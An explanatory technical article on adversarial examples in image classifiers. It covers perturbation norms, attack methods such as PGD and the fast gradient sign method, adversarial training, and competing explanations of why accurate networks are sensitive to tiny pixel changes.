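# Why accurate image classifiers react to tiny input changes, and what this says about the features they learn

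## Images as points, classifiers as functions, and what counts as a small change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, and the good ones correctly label more than nine in ten new photographs on standard tests. But someone who knows a network's inner workings can change the label it gives a photograph by altering the photograph so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers first described this weakness in deep networks in 2013. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and for an ordinary network one exists near almost any photograph.

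The network's accuracy on new photographs suggests that it has learned something real about cats and trucks, but the flipped labels suggest that this isn't what people use to recognize them. Researchers disagree about whether the flips come from the patterns that networks rely on, or from the large number of pixels and the way training works. The disagreement depends on what "small", "close" and "adversarial" mean.

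### An image as a list of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, usually take crops of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli do in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

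A list of 3,072 numbers is also a point in a space with 3,072 axes, called the input space. Every picture that fits on the grid is a point in this space, and the great majority of these points look like coloured static.

A classifier is then a function on this space. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual description, in which the network's last layer produces one score for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest number. Scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "truck" become about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the label is "cat". Labelling every point this way divides the input space into regions, each with one label, and the borders between them make up the decision boundary. Training adjusts the network's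 internal weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability.

### Measuring a change

Suppose an image has only three numbers, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and someone changes it to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90). The change, usually written δ, is (0.03, −0.04, 0). A norm boils such a list down to a single size, and two norms do most of the work in this field. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the formal versions:

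‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L∞ norm keeps only the biggest single change, here 0.04.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an experiment allows. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞, about 0.031. Each of a pixel's three numbers may then move up or down by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 numbers in the image may change at once. If they all change by the full 8 steps, the L2 size of the change is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that two images of random static are about 23 apart in L2.

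The two norms permit different kinds of change. Another standard CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5 in L2. Spread evenly, it moves each number by little more than 2 steps out of 255, but an attacker can also use all of it on one number and move that number by 127. Both norms stand in for "a person would not notice" without modelling human vision. This works reasonably well when the budget is small and poorly when it is large.

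### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Write h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, c(x) for the true label (what a careful person would say), and x′ for the altered image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers had been comparing h(x′) with three different things:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's label for the altered image differs from its label for the original.
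- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's label for the altered image is wrong for the altered image.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label for the altered image differs from the true label of the original.

The three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original image correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. If only the second condition holds, the error region and corrupted instance definitions still agree with each other. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier and small changes, so the choice of definition hardly matters in most experiments. Below, an adversarial example is an image changed within the budget so that the classifier's label changes and the true label does not.

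In theory, how robust a classifier looks can depend heavily on the definition. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it has no error region. It has many under the prediction-change definition, because any two neighbouring points on opposite sides of a true class border qualify. Diochnos and colleagues also analysed a toy problem in which inputs are strings of random bits and the correct answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks 100, including those 4. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 bit flips on average, but reaching an input on which the learned rule is wrong takes at most 5.

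### Searching for adversarial examples, and training on them

Nobody can check every point within the budget, so researchers search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of both attack and defence. It repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

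Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each of the image's numbers rises. The sign keeps only the direction. Each step therefore moves every number by a fixed amount α in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, and Π then brings any number outside the budget back within it. The search starts from a random point within the budget. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, where the step size and budget are on the 0–255 scale.

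This kind of search could get stuck at a point where the loss is well below its maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were nearly equal. They took this as evidence that other methods using only the gradient would not do much better. The result doesn't rule out rare points with much higher loss that such methods miss.

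Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest known search for a change that causes an error, within a stated size limit. A better search could find changes that this one missed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best model on the list has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Another model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger search lowered its score to 73.10%.

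Nearly all the high scorers use adversarial training. In Mądry and colleagues' version, the goal is to choose the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over images of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, PGD finds perturbations against the current network, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The strength of the search and the size of the network both affect the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step instead of PGD, the network became resistant to that narrow set of perturbations but not to PGD. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, gave every image the same label.

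Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on these images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack to 45.8%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average accuracy loss of 7.9 percentage points on unaltered images. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the worst case.

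An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another trained on the same data, even one with a different architecture. This is called transfer, and it means an attacker doesn't always need the target network. Transferred examples are usually less effective than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues' robust network had 45.8% accuracy under direct attack, 64.2% against examples made on a separately trained copy of itself, and 86.0% against examples made on an ordinarily trained version.

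### Where the label jumps

The scores of a standard neural network are a continuous function of the pixels, so a small enough change to the image changes the scores by as little as you like. Adversarial examples therefore don't show that the scores are discontinuous, though people sometimes say they show this of neural networks in general. The label does jump, because there is nothing between "cat" and "dog" for the classifier to output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Lipschitz Thinking* that any classifier that gives more than one label has such jumps, however good it is.

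We need to explain why the jumps lie so close to ordinary photographs when photographs of different classes are much further apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from every CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 steps out of 255. With a budget of 8 steps, even the closest two images could both move towards each other as far as allowed and still be 38 steps apart. The researchers found similar separation in three other datasets, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

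Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each point to the class with the nearest member. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. A move of size r can raise the first distance to at most r and lower the second to no less than r, so the label stays the same unless the two distances tie exactly at r. This rule measures distance to every possible image of each class, and a training set has only a sample of them, so the proof shows that a good boundary exists but not how to learn one.

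Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks withstand a good deal of random noise, and that the decision boundary is far from the image along most random directions. It is close only in particular directions, which are easy to find with a gradient search.

### Steepness

If the label flips a short way from an image to which the network gave a confident score, the scores must change fast in between. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast. A function f has Lipschitz constant L (no relation to the loss above) if L is the smallest number for which

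‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For a smooth function with a single output this is the largest size that its gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo and colleagues explain. A local version asks for the inequality only within some radius of a given image.

If the constant L is known, we can calculate a distance within which the label cannot change. With both distances in L2, Brau and colleagues give this radius as the gap between the top two scores divided by L√2. (The √2 is there because "cat" can fall while "dog" rises.) For the earlier scores of 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.1, or about 0.14. Conversely, if a search flips this label with a change of size 0.05, L must be at least 28. Steepness is only meaningful relative to the gap, because multiplying every score by ten makes both L and the gap ten times larger and leaves the boundary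 where it was.

*LiST* (2026) notes that computing a network's constant exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. An upper limit is easy to compute by multiplying the constants of the layers. If each of twenty layers stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.5, the whole network stretches them by at most 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The true value may be far lower, since one layer's most stretched direction need not line up with the next one's. A huge upper limit therefore doesn't show whether the network is steep near any actual photograph.

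### Three meanings of "local"

The word "local" causes a lot of confusion here, because it has at least three uses.

"Local" can refer to pixel distance. A feature, meaning any number computed from the image, is local in input space if small changes to the pixels change it only a little. The average brightness of the whole picture is local in this sense, because changing every pixel value by up to 8/255 changes the average by at most 8/255.

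"Local" can also refer to position in the picture. The early layers of many networks compute features from small patches, perhaps 3 × 3 pixels, and people call these features local because they ignore the rest of the image. This sense is separate from pixel distance. Average brightness depends on every pixel but changes little within the budget, while 100 times the difference between two neighbouring values depends on a tiny patch and can change by more than 6 within the same budget.

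The remaining use of "local" describes which training examples affect the answer, and it comes from older learning methods built on local kernels. A kernel here is a function that scores how similar two images are. A typical one, the Gaussian kernel, falls towards zero as the pixel distance between the images grows. To label a new image, such a method takes a vote among the training images, weighted by similarity, so only nearby training images have much effect on the result. The method therefore has little basis for labelling a new photograph that is far, in pixel distance, from every training image. Non-local generalisation means labelling such photographs correctly.

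## The first experiments and the argument about non-local generalisation

A method that votes among nearby training images needs examples wherever the right answer changes. In 2009 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that this makes such local methods a poor fit for images. With a Gaussian kernel, the number of training examples required grows in proportion to the number of times the right answer switches between "4" and "not a 4" along a straight line through input space. Images of the same thing can also be very far apart in that space. Rotating or shrinking a handwritten 4 changes many of its pixel values, so a local method needs examples of 4s at many angles and sizes.

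Bengio expected deep networks to do better because they describe an image with many features at once. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations, and a network can learn the features without an example of every combination. That gives it a built-in tendency, or prior, towards non-local generalisation.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) noticed that people who argued this way were also making an assumption about nearby images, and showed that it was false for every network they tried. The assumption was that a network able to recognize a car from an unfamiliar side would also recognize a familiar photograph of a car after a change too small to see.

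### The smallest change that flips a label

For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they replaced it with an easier problem:

minimise c · |r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

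The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label a high probability, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. A very large c leaves the image almost unchanged and the label as it was, while a very small c flips the label with a bigger change than necessary, so the researchers looked for the value at which the label only just flips. They write of the minimum c, which looks like a slip, since the smallest change comes from the largest c that still flips the label. For each c they used L-BFGS, an optimiser that follows the gradient and uses its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing. It can miss the true minimum on a neural network, so the sizes below are upper limits on the smallest change.

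Szegedy and colleagues report these sizes as "distortion", the L2 size of the change divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image. This is roughly the typical change to one value.

Their best-known result is for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They altered photographs that it had labelled correctly until it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the altered photographs look the same as the originals. The researchers picked the published examples at random. They report that the search never failed for any image or network they studied.

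### Chosen changes, random noise and other networks

Most of their measurements used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. One network, FC100-100-10, has two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. It labelled all the training images correctly and got 1.64% of the test images wrong. This is how it did on altered training images:

| Change to the images | Average distortion | Error of FC100-100-10 |
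|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% |
| Adversarial, made for a linear classifier | 0.062 | 2% |
| Adversarial, made for a larger network of the same type | 0.065 | 20.3% |
| Adversarial, made for a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on its weights | 0.14 | 48.1% |
| Adversarial, made for FC100-100-10 itself | 0.058 | 100% |

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes made for the network caused 100% error, while noise five times as large caused 5%. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

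Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, also failed. One with a test error of 7.4% reached 100% error at a distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the deeper network's 0.058. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, the type behind most image classifiers of the time. Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested one in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Its test error was 0.9%, and an average distortion of 0.095 raised it to 100%.

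Adversarial changes might transfer between networks because the networks were trained on the same images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They made adversarial changes for a network trained on one half and gave the altered images to a network of the same design trained on the other. The second network's error was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size and 2.1% for unaltered images. The effect is small, but these changes only just cross the first network's decision boundary. When the researchers enlarged each change to a distortion of 0.1, keeping its direction, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

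The jump makes sense if the two boundaries are close together but not identical. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) later measured such gaps on MNIST. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average (in L2), and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A change that goes modestly past the first boundary will often cross the second one too.

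Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in AlexNet's layers by computing an upper limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. The network's nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, which can't increase distances, so the limit for a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the remaining three. Their product is about 790,000. As the researchers acknowledged, such large upper limits don't prove that adversarial examples exist, and they don't explain transfer.

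They suggested penalising these limits during training. Gu and Rigazio tried a related penalty on how strongly each layer's output responds to its input. For a network much like FC100-100-10, the average distortion needed to fool it rose by about a quarter, from 0.084 to 0.107, while test error rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. The search still found a distortion that fooled the network for every image.

### An argument from near failures

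Put next to Bengio's case, these results suggest an argument about what networks learn:

- An accurate network correctly labels new images that are far, in pixel distance, from every training image.
- The same network mislabels images that are extremely close to ones it labels correctly, including its own training images.
- So pixel similarity does not explain the network's success, and it must be using features that are not local in input space.

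Szegedy and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that networks classify distant images accurately, and did not measure how far their own test images were from the training images. The claim is plausible for photographs, since two pictures of a car from different sides have little in common pixel by pixel, but it is weaker for MNIST. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s and found that its weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. A classifier with those weights roughly compares each digit with the two averages, pixel by pixel, and it got only 2.7% of digits wrong. Pixel similarity is therefore enough to classify most of these digits, so the argument depends on results for photographs, such as the one for AlexNet.

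### Random changes and chosen ones

The claim about near images is true of chosen changes but mostly false of random ones. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how big the difference should be. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. A change chosen to point straight at the boundary needs length r to reach it. A random unit vector in d dimensions has components whose squares add up to 1, so its component along any given line is typically about 1/√d. A random change therefore has to be about √d times as long to reach the boundary, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 times for a typical ImageNet network.

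In a middle case, an attacker may use only m randomly drawn directions but can combine them freely. The required length is then about √(d/m) times r, or ten times r if m is 1% of d. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m as low as 1% of d, and the average lengths were within about 10% of the prediction. This suggests that the boundaries are close to flat near ordinary images. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that attack success on 10,000 ImageNet images also depends consistently on m/d.

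Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes on the same images. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images and recorded whether any of them flipped the label. Random changes up to twice the size of the successful attack flipped the label for 0.17% of the images, and changes up to five times the size did so for 2.57%. At ten times the size, the figure was about 41%. On ImageNet, with the standard network ResNet50, it was 2.5% even at ten times the size.

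The 41% is too high for a flat boundary whose nearest point the attack had found. In that case, 2,000 random changes at ten times the size would flip the label for fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 10,000. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack, which searched along a single direction, overestimated the distance. The main finding still holds. Sutton and colleagues call such classifiers "probabilistically stable" but deterministically unstable, and point out that testing with random noise is a very inefficient way to discover the instability.

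Noise does cause a few errors, and those few turn out to be informative. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the fact that for a flat boundary the error rate under noise fixes the distance to the boundary:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image with this much noise is about 5.5 from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than the noisy images are. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate and the distance for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the results for most images were close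 to the formula. The networks that departed from it most had been adversarially trained, and their nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts.

A network can classify an image correctly 99% of the time under heavy noise and still misclassify another image very close to the original, even if its decision boundary is not unusually shaped. Local generalisation, in Szegedy and colleagues' sense, therefore holds on average but not in the worst case.

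### Sensitivity and reliance

Worst-case failures rule out one simple alternative to the claim that the network succeeds by using non-local features. Under this alternative, the network in effect gives every image the label of the nearest training image. Yang and colleagues measured a gap between CIFAR-10 classes large enough that changing a training photograph by 8 steps could not flip such a classifier's label. A network whose label flips under that change must be following some other rule.

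Linear classifiers on raw pixels fail in the same way, though, so the failures aren't specific to the features that depth makes possible. Local methods can also give wrong labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a shallow RBF network, which responds strongly only to images near a stored centre. When they let every MNIST pixel change by 0.25, a large amount, the network mislabelled 55.4% of the images. Its average confidence in those wrong labels was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% for its labels on unaltered images. A deeper network was 97.6% confident in its mistakes when pixels could change by the same amount. However, RBF units generalise poorly, which is roughly what one would expect from Bengio's argument.

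A bigger gap in the argument is that an adversarial search measures a classifier's *sensitivity* to a direction in input space, but the conclusion is about its *reliance* on that direction. A classifier is sensitive to a direction if a small move that way changes its scores a lot. It relies on a direction if its accuracy on ordinary images depends on the information there, so that scrambling this information across images would make it less accurate.

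A classifier can be extremely sensitive to an input without relying on it at all, as an example with two inputs shows. Let the first input, u, be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Let the second, v, be random noise that is always +0.01 or −0.01 and has no connection to the label. Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" when u + 20v is positive and "dog" otherwise. On real data, 20v is never more than 0.2 in size, so the output is always correct, and it would still be correct if v were set to zero. But a change of at most 0.06 in v flips any output, while flipping it through u alone takes a change of at least 0.8.

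Tanay and Griffin proved the general version for linear classifiers. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt along it until it lies very close to every data point, with no effect on accuracy. In their experiments, weak regularisation (a light penalty on large weights) caused this tilting and made the adversarial examples stronger. Similarly, in the linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, a heavier penalty raised the distortion needed to fool them from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

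Some evidence suggests that this happens in deep networks too. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built an artificial visual task with a known class boundary. A network trained on practically unlimited data made its ordinary errors near that boundary, on images that people also find hard, but its adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only changes that resulted in images the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Most of the sensitivity was therefore to changes that never occur in the data, so training does little to correct it.

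Transfer suggests that the sensitive directions are not accidents of one training run, because two networks that share no training images are unlikely to become sensitive in the same directions by chance. But the two halves of MNIST come from the same source, so both vary little in the same directions, and the networks had the same design and training method. Transfer shows that the sensitivity has a common cause, which might be a useful pattern in the images or something else the networks share.

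Researchers often infer from adversarial examples that networks generalise by using different features from the ones people use. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat the examples as strong evidence for this, citing their transfer between networks and the existence of universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network when added to most images. These facts make it hard to dismiss adversarial examples as random flaws, but they don't show that the features involved produce the network's accuracy. Showing that requires testing whether the patterns in the perturbations can predict labels on their own, which later work on non-robust features set out to do.

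### Are adversarial examples like the rational numbers?

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested how a network can generalise well and still have errors next to nearly every image. Adversarial examples, they proposed, may be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a real number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational.

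Tanay and Griffin wrote down a classifier that fits this conjecture exactly. It should answer "+" for positive numbers and "−" for negative ones, but it gets every rational number wrong. It is perfect on randomly chosen real numbers, yet every one of them has errors arbitrarily close by. They then asked why training would ever produce such a rule. The only explanation offered with the conjecture is a suggestion that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

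Taken literally, the conjecture can't be right for an ordinary network. The network's scores vary continuously with the image, so if "cat" has the highest score, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around the image, and that ball contains no adversarial examples. By the same reasoning, an adversarial example with a clear lead for the wrong label is surrounded by a small ball of other adversarial examples. Rational numbers differ because every interval around one contains irrationals.

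Adversarial examples might still lie in tiny scattered pockets near every image. Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested this in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* by adding noise to adversarial images and checking whether the wrong label persisted. They used 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to eliminate the wrong labels completely, especially on ImageNet. This suggests that adversarial images are far from being isolated points, although the regions around them were less stable than those around the original images.

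Tramèr and colleagues measured how many independent directions these regions extend in. For a fully connected MNIST network with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 adversarial directions at right angles to one another, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time. This budget is large, about three times the average distance to the boundary. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found only about 15 such directions, about 2 of which fooled both networks. Ford and colleagues plotted flat slices through input space and found that an error from random noise and an error from PGD lay in the same connected region.

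*Multi-attacks* (2023) later revived part of the original picture. It describes single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 ImageNet photographs, make the classifier assign each one to a separately chosen wrong class. Applying a simple model to the number of photographs that one perturbation can affect in this way gives an estimate of around 10¹⁰⁰ distinct high-confidence regions around every image. The figure is very rough, but it suggests that an image's surroundings are crowded with wrong labels. This is compatible with the other findings, since a space with 150,528 dimensions has room for an enormous number of regions that each extend in many directions.

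Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected the comparison with rational numbers. They started from an MNIST image, moved steadily in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and found that the wrong labels stayed the same over long stretches. They also argued that if errors occurred only at very precise points, different networks would be unlikely to share them. They thought the direction of a change matters much more than the exact point it reaches, because a linear function adds up many small changes.

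## How many small pixel changes add up to a large effect

A linear classifier shows the adding-up most simply. It has one weight for each number in the image, and its score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

plus a constant. A positive score means "cat", say, and a negative one "dog". Adding a change η to the image moves the score by w·η, whatever the image was. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out how large this movement can get when no number may change by more than ε. Each term wᵢηᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The most effective change is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and it moves the score by

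ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight.

Take a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and weights that all have size 0.01. One pixel value can move the score by only 0.0003, but all of them together move it by 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The ratio between the two is √n, about 55. (It is nearer 44 if the weights follow a bell curve.)

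Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the loss is close to linear around an image, its gradient acts like the weights of a linear model, and the allowed change that raises the loss most is ε·sign(∇L). This is the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single large step of PGD. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised a linear classifier's error to 99.9% and a deeper network's to 89.4%. On ImageNet, it changed a network's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. One straight step would rarely work if the loss curved sharply, so these results support the linear account.

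*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the explanation that small pixel changes add up because the network is nearly linear. A ReLU network is exactly linear inside each of many small regions, and the paper reports that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them, more than a line in a random direction does. The network is therefore not exactly linear along that path. But the slope may change very little from one region to the next, in which case the small changes would still add up to a large effect.

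In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested the role of the slope more directly. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, including adversarial training and a gradient penalty, and attacked them with PGD. Networks with the same average gradient size were almost equally vulnerable, regardless of how they had been trained. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, so the result is weaker evidence about larger changes.

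### Does the ordinary signal grow too?

Tanay and Griffin argued that larger images do not in themselves make a classifier more vulnerable, even though ε·m·n grows with n. They reasoned that the ordinary score w·x also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the attack gains nothing relative to the signal. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Flipping 99% of the labels took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is almost the same change per pixel.

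In one constructed problem, a linear classifier isn't vulnerable to small pixel changes at all. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier had weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To flip its label, someone has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the classes.

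In this example the weights line up with the difference between the classes, so the signal and the attack's effect both grow as n. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of w·x mostly cancel and the score grows only as √n, while the attack's effect still grows as n. Which case applies depends on what the classifier has learned.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a related correction. Before training, programmers normally set a network's weights to random values of typical size 1/√n, so that outputs don't grow with the number of inputs. With m = 1/√n, the attack's effect is ε√n rather than proportional to n. At ε = 8/255, the effect is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12 for an ImageNet image, while the ordinary output stays roughly the same size. Simon-Gabriel's team proved this √n growth of the gradient for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, including convolutional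 ones.

The researchers then tested whether the gradients still grow as √n after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network of similar design at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew as √n, and the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than the images.

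This is the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin found with enlarged digits, but the two results are compatible. A linear classifier with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, and in their experiment it was a smooth pattern at both sizes. A deep network starts from rough random weights, and ordinary training may leave much of that roughness in place. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, although accuracy began to fall at about that point. High dimension therefore makes it easy for small changes to add up, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

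### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is the tilting described earlier. Photographs fill only a thin part of input space, and outside that part the boundary can tilt towards them.

Two dimensions are enough to show how close it can get. Suppose every cat is near (1, 0) and every dog near (−1, 0), and the second coordinate varies with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The natural boundary is the vertical line through the origin, at distance 1 from a typical cat. Now tilt the line by an angle θ, so that the score is

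x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

A cat at (1, 0) is now cos θ from the boundary. At 89° this is 0.017, so the boundary is 57 times closer than before. Yet the classifier is just as accurate, because a cat gets the wrong label only if its second coordinate falls below about −0.017, which is 17 standard deviations from the average. The shortest change that flips the label is almost entirely in the second coordinate, along which real cats and dogs hardly differ.

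The data need not form two tight clusters. For a bell-shaped cloud of points with variance v₁ along the first axis and v₂ along the second, Tanay and Griffin calculated the share of points that change label when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂:

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₁) ]

With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.000001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

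A tilt can be harmless to accuracy, and overfitting is one reason training would produce one. In the black-and-white problem, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A classifier with a suitable penalty on its weights was only 3° from the line joining the two class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier was 87° away. It labelled every training image correctly, including the noise, by exploiting small coincidences among the pixels. A barely visible, noise-like change then flipped its labels, even though the classifier was linear. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° with the heaviest penalty to 83° with the lightest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

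Like overfitting, whitening can make a classifier sensitive to tiny changes. This standard preprocessing step rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, which magnifies directions in which the original pixels hardly vary. When Tanay and Griffin tried it, the classifier's test error was 1.5%, better than the 2.7% above, but its boundary was so close to the images that a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip a label. With the boundary that close, random changes flip labels too, which isn't how deep networks behave.

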